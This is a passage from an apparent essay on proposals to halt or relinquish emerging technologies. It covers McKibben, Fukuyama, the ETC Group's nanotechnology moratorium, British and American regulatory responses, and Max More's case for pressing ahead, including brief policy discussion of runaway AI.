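Most of the book's argument concerns germline engineering, which changes the genes of sperm, eggs or early embryos. Every cell of the resulting child carries the change, and the child's own children may inherit it. Somatic gene therapy alters some of the cells of a person who already exists, and the change isn't inherited. McKibben accepted somatic therapy within limits but opposed germline engineering.

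He was writing when germline engineering looked fairly close. Scientists at the University of Wisconsin had just made targeted changes in human embryonic stem cells, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, openly favoured adding genes to make better human beings. But some prominent geneticists wanted to stop. The Nation reports that Eric Lander, who led the team that decoded the largest part of the human genome, called in 2000 for an absolute ban on human germline gene therapy. Lander wanted society to have to repeal a ban before anyone went ahead, though he was not certain that people should never do it.

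McKibben's main objection was that a daughter whose parents chose her temperament or intelligence would spend her life unsure which of her feelings and abilities were her own. "You will have robbed her of the last possible chance of understanding her life," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. He also imagined a monk whose parents had engineered him to be pious, and called him a robot for all practical purposes.

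The online newsletter NetFuture called this line of argument self-defeating. Bailey explained the problem in *Enough already*, a hostile review for the libertarian magazine Reason. If genes program people, everyone is already programmed by genes they got at random, and if genes do not program people, an engineered child is no robot either. Bailey added that cheap genetic testing would soon let everybody learn what their random genes were doing, so ignorance could not be the basis of anyone's freedom.

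This is a good objection to McKibben's talk of robots, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He is troubled that someone else chose the child's genes. Parents who engineer a gene are acting on a plan for their child, even if the gene only nudges the child in one direction, whereas nobody intends a random gene. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had made a similar argument in 2001. Parents also impose plans through piano lessons, but a child can argue with the teacher and eventually quit.

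### Machines that do everything

McKibben's argument against nanotechnology didn't depend on gray goo, though he discussed it. The Nation describes his best-case scenario for the technology as a "soft dehumanization", in which invisible molecular robots do all the work and keep everyone healthy. People would gladly accept each benefit, but they would then have nothing left to strive for, and eventually they might not even die.

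McKibben knew that few readers would welcome an objection to immortality, which he wrote was a little like arguing against ice cream. Margaret Atwood, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, singled out his account of immortal minds spending their days on questions such as why there is something rather than nothing. "Not to be impolite," McKibben asked, "but for this we trade our humanity?" He also quotes a speech by Max More criticising Mother Nature. More saw death as her worst mistake.

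Artificial intelligence got less attention, mostly as one way people might merge with machines or be replaced by them. McKibben's argument is also weaker for AI than for genetic engineering. People still run marathons even though cars are much faster, and they kept playing chess after Deep Blue's victory. A superior machine doesn't change the runner or the chess player, so their effort is still their own. But it can take away work that matters because somebody needs the result, such as a doctor's or a carpenter's. That is a real loss, and McKibben's marathon example doesn't show how bad it would be.

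McKibben's command of the science was uneven. A sympathetic reviewer in The Nation pointed out that he had written of "a single base pair of genes", which makes no sense, since a gene is a long run of base pairs. The reviewer also thought the medical nanorobots belonged in science fiction. Such mistakes weaken his argument less than they would Joy's, because McKibben was asking whether people should want these things if they could have them. Feasibility still matters, though, because there is no need to give up machines that nobody can build.

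### Societies that gave something up

Supporters often said that nobody could stop the new technologies. McKibben replied that people had given up or limited technologies before. The reviews in The Nation and The New York Review of Books list his examples: China gave up its large ocean-going ships in the fifteenth century, Japan gave up guns in favour of the samurai sword, and the Amish, a Christian community in North America, still keep telephones out of their homes. He also cited the atomic bomb, which no country has used in war since 1945.

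The Amish are the most useful of these examples. They judge each invention separately by what it would do to their community, which is roughly what McKibben wanted everyone to do. But they can decline things partly because their neighbours don't, and they can still use the hospitals those neighbours run. In China and Japan, rulers made the decision, and in the nineteenth century foreign warships forced their way into both countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Please, sir, could I have less?* notes that McKibben admits that only authoritarian governments have had much success in denying progress. None of his examples is a democracy giving up a technology that many of its own citizens wanted.

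### Who decides what is enough?

Bailey saw no reason to limit other people's choices just because a healthy writer in a rich country may well feel that he has enough. He thought genetic engineering would widen those choices by sparing children from disease and lengthening their lives, and he called McKibben's view of freedom "exactly backward".

McKibben called genetic enhancements for children "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of". He meant that the child does not choose them, and he thought parents would soon lose their choice too. Once some parents bought improvements, the rest would have to follow or watch their children fall behind. Each year's babies would need the latest version, and those born the year before would be out of date before they grew up. This argument about competition is persuasive for advantages such as height, where a child gains mainly by being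 taller than others, so nobody is better off if every family pays for five extra centimetres. But it is not persuasive for health, since a child without cystic fibrosis is better off even when no other child has it.

McKibben argued that couples at risk of passing on an inherited disease do not need genetic engineering. They can use pre-implantation genetic diagnosis, in which doctors create several embryos outside the body, test them and implant one without the disease. He also opposed letting parents engineer an embryo against a mere risk, such as that of diabetes, and told Salon that doing so was "the double black diamond ski slope of all slippery slopes".

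Watson had defended germline engineering as a protection against epidemics like AIDS. McKibben called this a joke. He argued that rich countries would not spend 50 cents a year on bed nets to protect poor people from malaria, so they were unlikely to provide fertility clinics everywhere. He thought germline engineering was for the very rich. He also argued that curing the ill and feeding the hungry "lie within our present powers" or within the ordinary progress of medicine.

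McKibben's reply about the poor is convincing, because they mostly lack things that rich people already have. His reply about the sick is only partly convincing. He told Salon that safer genetic methods could deal with sickle cell anaemia, and in 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved a somatic treatment that edits the patient's own blood-forming cells. But many people have diseases that ordinary medicine can't cure and may not cure in their lifetimes. McKibben could tell them only that permitted research would probably produce a cure, and he had no way of knowing that.

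### Fukuyama and the state

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist famous for arguing that history ends with liberal democracy as the final form of government, reached a similar conclusion from politics. One reply to his argument had been that history could not end while science went on changing what people are. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he largely accepted this. He thought that human rights depend on a nature that all people share. He also thought that "a technology powerful enough to reshape what we are", as quoted by the book-review site Brothers Judd, might harm liberal democracy. People born with engineered advantages might stop regarding others as equals.

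McKibben wanted to persuade people to restrain themselves, although he also wanted to keep engineers away from the germline. Fukuyama relied on the state, calling for a ban on reproductive cloning and for regulators who would permit therapy while restricting enhancement, the improvement of healthy people. In Reason's *Biotech Tyranny*, a critic objected that such regulators could take away basic freedoms on vague grounds of social harm. Fukuyama said he was only extending existing institutions. The critic feared that zealots would capture the process and bring their philosophy or religion into family life. Even a regulator without zealots would find it hard to separate therapy from enhancement, since a vaccine gives a healthy person a resistance to disease that nature did not provide.

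Fukuyama also answered Joy directly in an exchange in New Perspectives Quarterly, which Molloy (2001) forwarded to a mailing list in *Fukuyama on Bill Joy's relinquishment*. Asked whether relinquishment was viable, Fukuyama said it would be extremely difficult, "beginning with the scientists themselves". In his experience, scientists met the idea that society might want to slow technology down with "a wall of incomprehension". He said they had assumed since Francis Bacon, in the seventeenth century, that scientific progress was good for everyone. He hoped Joy might help people question this assumption. He also pointed out that diplomacy and deterrence had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but he attributed this to the specific character of those weapons.

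Jacques Attali, whose four utopias Joy had used, was even more doubtful. He said nobody would renounce science, but scientists might steer it, perhaps through a new version of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists and public figures met during the Cold War to try to prevent nuclear war.

Fukuyama exaggerated, since Lander, a leading scientist, understood the idea and called for a ban. But if most scientists were as Fukuyama described them, Joy could not expect much from an oath, and people outside science would have to set the limits.

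### Rejecting industrial technology as a whole

Critics often called McKibben a Luddite, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Some people in the 1990s accepted the name. The best known was Kirkpatrick Sale, an American writer who published a history of the Luddites, *Rebels Against the Future*, in 1995 and smashed a computer on stage. Sale rejected violence against people. He wanted small communities living within the limits of their local environment, and he expected industrial civilisation to collapse anyway. In 1995 he bet Kevin Kelly of Wired $1,000 that it would collapse by 2020. The editor who judged the bet ruled for Kelly.

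Kaczynski, whose passage on intelligent machines had deeply disturbed Joy, wanted revolutionaries to bring down the industrial system. He argued in his 1995 manifesto that technology is a single system whose good parts cannot be separated from its bad ones. Modern medicine, for example, needs the chemistry, computing and wealth of an advanced economy. He also expected that treating disease genetically would lead step by step to engineering human beings, whatever code of ethics people adopted.

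Unlike Kaczynski, McKibben and Fukuyama wanted to keep industrial medicine and refuse particular uses of it. Kaczynski shared McKibben's belief that people need goals that take effort, but he thought only serious goals, such as getting food, would do. He dismissed athletic achievement as a "surrogate activity", which would include McKibben's marathon.

Whether a partial refusal can last depends on whether it has a clear stopping point. Genetic engineering has one, because a change is either inheritable or it isn't. AI has no such boundary, so a society that wanted to keep useful programs while refusing superhuman ones would have to invent one.

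### A war over superhuman machines

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who had tried to build artificial brains from evolving circuits, thought people would fight over that boundary. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that the main political question of the century would be whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than humans. He called supporters Cosmists, because they would see building godlike machines as humanity's destiny. Opponents, whom he called Terrans, would think it wasn't worth the risk of extinction. A third group would try to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains.

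De Garis expected no compromise. The Terrans would have to strike before the first artilect existed, because afterwards they would be too weak, and the Cosmists would know this and prepare. He thought the war, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, could kill billions of people. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, though he dreaded the war he predicted.

His forecast is best read as an argument about incentives, since he had no evidence for the size of either camp. He assumes that each side cares about this issue more than anything else, and that the Terrans can't win by voting. Early opponents of AI, including McKibben, have instead worked through elections and local planning decisions.

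### McKibben on AI since 2023

McKibben returned to the subject after the first wave of chatbots, in a 2023 newsletter post titled *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*. He said that *Enough* had come too early, like most warnings. He supported the open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he wanted to slow the work by any peaceful means.

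The usual argument for hurrying was medical. An AI program had worked out the shapes of proteins much faster than laboratory experiments could, which would speed up the search for drugs. McKibben replied that ordinary scientists might do the same in a generation or two, and that humanity has plenty of time if it doesn't destroy itself. He admitted that some people may die because a drug comes too late for them, but thought that avoiding extinction mattered more. In 2003 he had said that cures didn't require the dangerous technologies. By 2023 his case for delay depended on the danger of extinction, which brought him closer to Joy.

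He still thought a safe AI would take away some pleasure. People enjoy drawing or chess when they are at the limit of their ability, he wrote, so a program that makes the activity easier makes it less enjoyable. He ended the post, much as he had ended the book's argument, by praising the human ability to decide not to do something.

By early 2026 McKibben had a more practical target, data centres. In *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, he called a proposed moratorium on new ones "sound". Towns or counties in at least fourteen American states had already paused their construction, and more than 200 groups had asked for a national halt. He wanted society to pause before remaking itself and burning far more gas for electricity, though he wasn't sure a pause was possible while the Trump administration insisted on staying ahead of China.

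In September several AI industry leaders said they supported some kind of slowdown. McKibben (2026), in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, gave much of the credit to local resistance to data centres and to a few young people in the industry who had spoken out. Much of that resistance began with complaints about water, noise and land, though he thought it was also a chance for people to stand up to the billionaires behind the technology. The resistance owed rather little to the idea that human beings are good enough as they are, which suggests that voters may accept limits on AI without accepting his reasons.

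McKibben still gives those reasons. In *A human environmentalism*, published on 6 October, McKibben (2026) listed pollution, lost jobs and the chance of mass death as good grounds to "pull the plug" on AI, to the extent that is still possible. He then raised a further worry, which he found harder to describe, about what AI does to the meaning of being human.

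## The campaign for a nanotechnology moratorium and the governments' answer

In the summer of 2002 the ETC Group, which had spent most of the previous twenty years on biotechnology, asked heads of state to stop companies from producing new nanomaterials. Officials could have put this halt into effect, because the ETC Group named both the activity and the people who should stop it. Joy had never said exactly which research should end, and McKibben relied mainly on persuasion.

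### What the ETC Group asked for

ETC Group's *No Small Matter!* (2002) called on the leaders due to meet that August at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It also called for an open international process to evaluate how the technology would affect health, the environment and society.

Their evidence came from a meeting at the US Environmental Protection Agency in March 2002. Researchers from Rice University in Texas reported that nanoparticles, which are usually less than 100 billionths of a metre across, had built up in the livers of laboratory animals and could enter living cells. One of them, the engineer Mark Wiesner, worried about carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of pure carbon shaped rather like asbestos fibres, and asked whether they were "the next best thing to sliced bread,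 or the next asbestos". He thought they posed little threat for the moment because they clump together, but other researchers were working on ways to separate them.

The campaigners' best example of weak regulation was sunscreen. Titanium dioxide is white in ordinary grains but transparent at the nanoscale, so the nanoscale form no longer met the American definition of an opaque sunblock. The Food and Drug Administration dropped opacity from the definition and classed the particles as a grade of the approved ingredient, although it could have treated them as a new one. ETC Group pointed out that the industry could call its materials new to get patents and familiar to avoid safety tests.

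ETC Group's *The Big Down*, an 80-page study published in January 2003, repeated the demand and added that molecular manufacturing, as Drexler imagined it, must not go ahead "even in the laboratory" until society broadly understood and had assessed it. The campaigners also wanted an international convention for evaluating new technologies and a United Nations centre to monitor corporate power. They based all this on the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of proof of harm is no reason to put off protection against a serious possible harm. They took this to mean that developers must show their technology is safe.

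The demand specified what should stop more clearly than when it could resume. Semiconductor Digest (2002) reported that the halt would last until American regulators had tested the products and found them harmless to the environment, but the ETC Group's own wording set no such test. It was also unclear whether "new nanomaterials" included the particles already in sunscreen. By 2004 the group said its moratorium also covered synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories, until governments adopted best practices for research. A New York Times article, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2003), compared the group's publications to Microsoft software because each version was compatible with the last but added new features.

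Opponents made the demand sound broader than it was. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* described it as a call for an "immediate, comprehensive global moratorium on the development of nanotechnology". Such a moratorium would have stopped basic research on new materials, which the 2003 demand would have allowed.

### How its reasons differed from Joy's

*The Big Down* introduces Joy only as the author of one of several acronyms for converging technologies, and once mistakenly calls him the chief executive of Sun. ETC Group took self-replication seriously, but it was a small part of the group's case. According to the group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince*, only four of the 80 pages in *The Big Down* discuss molecular manufacturing.

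The case for a halt depended mostly on toxicity, about which scientists knew very little. ETC Group's *No Small Matter II* (2003) described three studies of carbon nanotubes in the lungs of laboratory animals. Researchers in Warsaw thought a health risk unlikely. A NASA team found nanotubes more toxic than quartz dust, which causes the lung disease silicosis. DuPont's scientists found them less toxic than quartz and thought the damage eased after two months. All three teams put the nanotubes directly into the animals' airways instead of having the animals inhale them, and none followed the effects beyond 90 days.

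The campaigners concluded that a mandatory moratorium was "the only reasonable policy response". These studies are a good reason to protect workers and pay for better experiments, but a much weaker reason to stop production of every new nanomaterial, since they tested one kind of nanotube in one organ. Still, the ETC Group was right that companies were selling products before anyone had done the basic research. Vicki Colvin, who directed the Rice centre, said she had been stunned to find no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials in a field with more than 12,000 citations a year.

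*The Big Down* also gave reasons to do with power and poverty. It warned that patents would give a few companies control over the basic ingredients of manufacturing. It argued that earlier industrial revolutions had made many people poorer at first, and that new technology in an unjust society tends to widen the gap between rich and poor. It said that before accepting a technology, people should ask who owned it, who would benefit and who would pay if it did harm.

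The ETC Group's fear that too few people would control valuable technology was almost the opposite of Joy's fear that dangerous knowledge would reach too many. Publishing everything and abolishing patents might have satisfied the ETC Group's concern about monopoly, but it would have made Joy's problem worse.

A moratorium also addresses some of these concerns better than others. Toxicologists can test a particle during a halt, and production can then resume, but a halt doesn't change who owns the patents. A moratorium that had to last until governments had dealt with inequality as well as toxicity might never have ended.

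The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix had co-founded, thought the ETC Group had gone too far. It argued, Nanotechnology Now reported, that a global shutdown of molecular nanotechnology would drive research underground and could create a dangerous black market. This was a better objection to the laboratory ban than to the moratorium on nanomaterials, because a secret programme to build molecular machines is conceivable, but a black market in products such as transparent sunscreen is unlikely.

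### Greenpeace on nanotechnology and AI

In July 2003 Greenpeace published *Future Technologies, Today's Choices* (Arnall 2003), a review of nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and robotics that it had commissioned from Imperial College London. Arnall wrote that a nanotechnology moratorium imposed from outside seemed "both unpractical and probably damaging at present", because the field covered too many unrelated things for a ban to be easy to enforce, and work done in secret would be harder to keep safe. But he warned that the industry might bring a halt on itself if it ignored public opinion, and he asked it to spend far more on environmental research.

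Doug Parr, Greenpeace's chief scientist, was stricter in his foreword. He wanted regulators to treat the new materials as hazardous until somebody showed otherwise, and he praised a proposed European rule for chemicals, "no data, no market". He suggested a citizens' jury to help set research priorities. Greenpeace UK separately asked for a moratorium on releasing nanoparticles into the environment until there was clear evidence that this was safe. That was narrower than the ETC Group's demand, because a factory could still make nanotubes if it kept them contained.

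Arnall recommended no halt to AI research. He thought public debate should begin in 2003, because AI was entering people's lives inside larger products without their noticing. He was particularly worried that the US Department of Defense was developing software to search enormous collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, and combat aircraft that might eventually kill without a human decision. The nearest he came to proposing a halt was to cite a commentator who wanted one of the data-mining programmes shut down until Congress had reviewed it and created safeguards.

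Arnall also quoted a rule, proposed by the AI researcher Blay Whitby in 1984, that would have required anyone installing an AI system to make sure a human took moral or legal responsibility for the results of a malfunction. Arnall found little sign that anybody had followed this up.

Arnall mostly sided with the AI researchers on the question of machines as capable as people. In 1999 a campaigner named Nicholas Albery sought signatures for an international commission to monitor and control AI, in case computers surpassed the human brain and turned against humanity. Arnall thought the fear of a takeover was not well founded, and cited researchers who expected safeguards and human supervision to prevent one. They thought it more likely that people would gradually become dependent on machines. Such dependence is close to the outcome Kaczynski described in the passage that troubled Joy, but Arnall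 suggested no policy to address it.

He justified the lack of urgency by writing that full AI would not arrive in our lifetimes, because it would take a long series of conceptual breakthroughs whose timing is very hard to predict. But that difficulty also means nobody can be confident that the breakthroughs are a lifetime away.

The industry gave him little credit for rejecting a moratorium. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Greenpeace Wades Into Nano Debate With Report That Calls For Caution* (2003), the head of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an American trade group, called the study "industrial terrorism".

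### Prince Charles and the Royal Society

By then nanotechnology had become front-page news in Britain. In April 2003 newspapers ran headlines about gray goo and reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology and wanted the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to discuss the risks. ETC Group, citing news reports, said that his concern came partly from *The Big Down* and that he had ordered several copies. The group accused the industry and some scientists of trying to marginalise him.

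The prince had helped to start the British argument over genetically modified food, so scientists and ministers had reason to take notice. Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, was determined to keep nanotechnology from becoming a similar scare. In June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent study. The prince probably made the study seem more urgent, but the government's Better Regulation Taskforce had already told ministers to show that they had clear policies for keeping people safe while research continued.

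In July 2004 the prince wrote in the Independent on Sunday that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He feared an unforeseen disaster like thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects around 1960. His worry was much closer to the ETC Group's than to Joy's.

The two academies published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties* at the end of that month. They saw no case for a moratorium on laboratory or commercial production of nanomaterials, provided governments introduced suitable regulation and funded research. They found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and thought regulators had more urgent concerns.

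Their recommendations were nevertheless restrictive. The academies said that factories and laboratories should treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous and keep them out of waste as far as possible. Regulators should treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, and scientific advisers should assess such ingredients before companies put them in consumer products. The academies also proposed prohibiting the use of loose nanoparticles to clean up polluted land or water until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. This was close to what Greenpeace had asked for, and the academies accepted the ETC Group's main scientific point, that a substance's dangers can change with the size of its particles.

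### The American Act and the 2006 review

The United States had made its own decision seven months earlier, in December 2003, when President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. Congress had considered an earlier version of the bill that April at a hearing on nanotechnology's possible effects on society, the House Science Committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). Kurzweil was one of the witnesses.

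The Act authorised about $3.7 billion of research over four years. It also required the national programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns as the technology developed. These expressly included the possible use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. The programme had to fund research on such questions and consult the public, for example through citizens' panels.

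The wording on AI is remarkable for a law of 2003, when most researchers thought such machines were a long way off, but it did not restrict anybody. It applied to AI only as a possible product of nanotechnology, and an official could comply by funding a study of the subject.

Congress also told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to consider whether responsible development required standards or guidelines. The topics included self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies and AI. Congress called for a separate study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible as a way of manufacturing. An earlier version of the bill had named molecular manufacturing instead, and the change annoyed Drexler's supporters. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure, which chemists could already make them do,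 whereas Drexler wanted machines that would put molecules in chosen places.

The council examined his proposal anyway, in *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems, but thought nobody could reliably predict their eventual speed, efficiency or error rates, or how complex their products could be. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory experimentally. The committee neither called the machines impossible nor treated them as a reason to stop. Its verdict was awkward for both sides, because it is hard to rule out or regulate a technology whose limits nobody can predict.

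### Why no government agreed to a halt

In 2000 the ETC Group, then called RAFI, had been part of a successful campaign for restraint. Countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against field trials of "terminator" crops, which were engineered to produce sterile seeds. That case involved one identifiable product and an international body that was already responsible for the subject. The term "nanotechnology" covered burn dressings, tennis rackets, car parts and computer chips. No international body was already responsible for it, and *The Big Down* itself said that no agency was taking the lead.

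Governments also had much to lose by stopping alone. They spent more than $2 billion on nanotechnology in 2002, and more than thirty had started research programmes. Parr described the spending as an arms race. When Joy called for relinquishment, the countries best able to carry it out were competing to develop the technology.

The uncertain evidence then weakened the campaigners' case. They held that under the precautionary principle, work should stop until companies had proved their products safe, but the British academies responded to the same uncertainty by recommending limits on exposure and more research. This was a reasonable answer to a danger that seemed local and gradual, since regulators could withdraw a toxic sunscreen. It would have been much less reassuring for a machine that copied itself, but neither academy expected one soon.

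So governments regulated the materials and funded research on their effects. In 2005 the US National Science Foundation set up centres for nanotechnology in society at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. In Britain, the academies had asked for a dedicated research centre on the risks of nanoparticles, but the government preferred to use its existing funding bodies. From 2006 it asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made, and in two years it received only about a dozen reports. Since 2013 the European Union has required companies to label nanomaterials in the ingredient lists of cosmetics, and since 2020 it has required them to give specific safety information about the nanoforms of chemicals they register.

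These measures came years after the products, which is what the ETC Group had complained about. Safety research was also slow to get money, and the American government was spending far more on developing the materials than on finding out whether they were safe. Colvin estimated in 2002 that less than $500,000 of a planned $710 million in federal spending would go to studying environmental impact. The ETC Group's figure of 2.9 percent, or about $20 million, was higher because it included research on environmental uses.

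### How much difference did Joy make?

In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, the American sociologist Hughes (2007) judged that Joy's call "has had little effect on policy deliberation" but had strengthened a growing movement against nanotechnology and biotechnology. Hughes took the dangers seriously, but he thought a moratorium was impossible and preferred global regulation.

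He was right that no government adopted relinquishment. But Joy's subjects had reached legislators, since the American Act lists self-replicating machines, defences against misuse and AI among its topics for study. Joy's influence can't be separated from that of Kurzweil and the Foresight Institute, who were promoting the same subjects in Washington but wanted the research to continue. Joy may have helped to put the questions on the agenda, but Congress assigned them to people who had no authority to halt research.

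The second half of Hughes's judgement is harder to confirm. He wrote that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers, and named the ETC Group as one of them. He also overstated the group's demand, describing it as a halt to all nanotechnology research. The 2002 call for a moratorium owed more to the scientists and engineers at Rice than to Joy. Joy mainly brought the campaigners publicity, some of it unhelpful. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* discussed him, Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* and the ETC Group together, which made it easy to dismiss a question about lung damage as science fiction.

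The ETC Group later moved closer to Joy's argument. In a release reposted by Indymedia UK (2004), it asked for an immediate moratorium on laboratory experiments in synthetic biology, the construction of new living systems, until society had debated the subject. It warned that such organisms might be difficult to control or contain. Living things already copy themselves, so this demand did not depend on anyone inventing an assembler.

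By March 2004 the European Commission had invited Arnall and Parr to contribute to its expert papers on nanotechnology, so some critics now had a place in the official discussion. Other organisations took up the original demand for a halt. In 2008 Wilhelmina Pelegrina, a campaigner in the Philippines, urged her government to stop both nanotechnology research and the sale of nanotechnology products until it had laboratory protocols and regulations in place (PCIJ 2008). Companies there did not have to label such products, so shoppers could not tell which ones contained nanoparticles.

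## The case for pressing ahead

The governments that rejected a nanotechnology moratorium did so mostly on practical grounds. Max More, a philosopher and the president of the Extropy Institute, thought a general halt would be wrong even if governments could enforce one. The institute had grown out of a magazine he helped to found in 1988. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the Extropians were unusual in combining radical technological optimism with libertarian politics.

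More replied to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 7 May 2000). He admired Joy's courage in setting out his fears but was irritated that Joy seemed to have read almost nothing by the people who had been thinking about these dangers for years.

More made two mistakes of his own. He wrote that Joy became alarmed after hearing a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec, but the conversation, in a hotel bar, was between Kurzweil and Searle. He also wrote that Joy never discusses Kurzweil's idea that people will merge with their machines, but Joy did discuss it and explained why he disliked it. The second mistake matters more, because merging was More's own answer to the danger of AI.

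### Why relinquishment could not work

Max More argued that Joy's plan needed the agreement of six billion people, who would never give it. Many desperately needed the goods and medicines that the new technologies might provide, and the technologies also offered weapons and defences. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought that enforcing it would create a dystopia.

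Max More found a partial halt even more worrying, because responsible people would stop while those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition" would carry on. He compared this to unilateral disarmament. He accepted some precautions, including Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment and Drexler's suggestion of nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient, but thought reckless developers would ignore those rules too. He concluded that open societies should speed up their research and use what they learned to build defences against nanomachines, engineered diseases and runaway AI.

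The figure of six billion makes the task look harder than it is, because very few of those people could build an advanced AI or a nanomachine. The argument about disarmament is better, but it assumes that the reckless can develop these technologies without help. If they mostly copy what careful researchers have done, a careful country that races ahead is developing the technologies for them. More doesn't discuss this possibility, although it was why the United States gave up biological weapons.

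### Why it would be wrong

More's moral argument was that a halt would prolong suffering that technology could end. Implants were already restoring people's hearing and sight, and he expected genetic engineering and nanotechnology to deal with many diseases and eventually with ageing. He wrote that he too worried about the extinction of human beings, and saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". He complained that crowds demonstrated against modified crops but never for faster research on ageing.

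The phrase "serial extinction" equates deaths from ageing with real extinction. When people die of old age, others live on and have children, but after a real extinction nobody does. How much the difference matters depends on whether you count people who don't exist yet. If you care only about those alive today, you could reasonably side with More, since ageing will kill most of them unless somebody finds a treatment. If you also care about later generations, you might accept a long delay to protect them. More didn't estimate the losses from a delay, but Bostrom later tried to.

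He also interpreted relinquishment in the broadest sense, as a ban that would cover even hearing implants. Joy had never proposed such a ban, though this reading was partly due to his vagueness.

More's two arguments partly conflict, because a halt that nobody obeys would not deprive anyone of a cure. His moral objection applies best to a partial halt, in which the careful countries would give up the cures along with the defences.

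### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is the best bet. A believer risks little and may win eternity in heaven, while an unbeliever gains little and may suffer for ever. More thought Joy was making the same kind of bet, with extinction in place of hell. If a halt sacrifices little and greatly reduces the chance of extinction, it is obviously the right choice. More complained that Joy, like Pascal, "loads the dice".

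The comparison with Pascal's wager is unfair to Joy on one point. Philosophers distrust the wager mainly because its reward is infinite. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite reward outweighs any ordinary sacrifice, so Pascal hardly needs evidence that God exists. Joy cited Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction is at least 30 percent, and people take precautions against much smaller risks. Suppose a successful halt would cut the risk from 30 percent to 15. With six billion people alive, that would save 900 million lives on average, a finite benefit that a large enough loss could outweigh. More could have attacked Leslie's figure, which was weak, but he never mentioned it and gave no estimate of his own.

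His objection is much stronger when applied to the chance that a halt would succeed. More put the chance of a successful global halt at "practically zero". If it is one in a thousand, the expected benefit in the example drops from 900 million lives to 900,000. If a failed attempt also raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, by disarming careful people, the expected loss would be about 60 million lives, making the attempt a terrible bet. But if the chance of success were one in ten, the expected benefit would be 90 million lives against an expected loss of 54 million, and the attempt could be worth making. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the case for attempting a halt depends on its chance of success.

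A common objection to Pascal's wager offers a better parallel than the one More drew. The objection is that Pascal forgot about other possible gods, one of whom might punish people for taking his bet. More thought Joy had similarly forgotten that trying to halt the technologies might itself cause the disaster.

### Merging with the machines

Joy thought engineered diseases were the most immediate threat, but More considered genetic engineering insignificant beside nanotechnology and runaway AI. He suggested that runaway AI had received less attention than nanotechnology because AI seemed to get further away with every step forward. He granted that people must keep working on the danger of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI", but he thought a global ban was futile. He thought researchers should deal with the dangers they could influence and prepare measures against rogue AIs.

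He recommended that humanity as a whole adopt a strategy from business. Dominant companies used to suppress inventions that threatened them, he wrote, but Cisco and Microsoft had learned to "embrace and extend" them. He argued that humanity should do the same with machine intelligence, with organisations building AI into the economy and people connecting their bodies directly to sensors, displays and computers. The more quickly and continuously people absorbed each advance, the smaller the risk that the technology would run away from them, because the machines would become part of them rather than their rivals.

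Microsoft was an awkward model for More to choose. Its competitors used the phrase "embrace and extend" to describe how Microsoft took control of other people's technologies, and Joy's company had sued it in 1997 over its altered version of the Java programming language. More also doesn't explain what would keep the human part of a merged being in charge once the machine part was doing most of the thinking.

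The plan also requires people to absorb machine intelligence as fast as it improves. A company can release better software every few months, but a new brain implant needs surgery and years of trials. Businesses have adopted AI quickly since the first chatbots, while implants that let someone control a computer by thought have reached only small numbers of patients, most of them paralysed. So far people have carried out only the economic half of More's plan. An economy that relies more and more on AI but is run by unenhanced people looks a lot like the drift into dependence that Kaczynski described and Joy feared. Merging also offers little protection from an AI whose makers choose not to merge with it.

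### More than survival

Max More suspected that he and Joy also disagreed about values. He thought Joy put safety and stability above everything, whereas he himself valued challenge, the relief of suffering and the drive to overcome human limits. "Like Nietzsche, I find mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate," he wrote. Joy had quoted Nietzsche's remark about the dangers of pursuing truth at any price, and More replied that Nietzsche liked the danger. More also argued that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, that would not make it the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge.

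In the conversation *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More said he had always felt dissatisfied with the limits of human wisdom, emotions and senses. McKibben thought limits like these give life its meaning. No experiment could settle this disagreement, and even proof that a halt would make extinction less likely would not be enough to persuade More.

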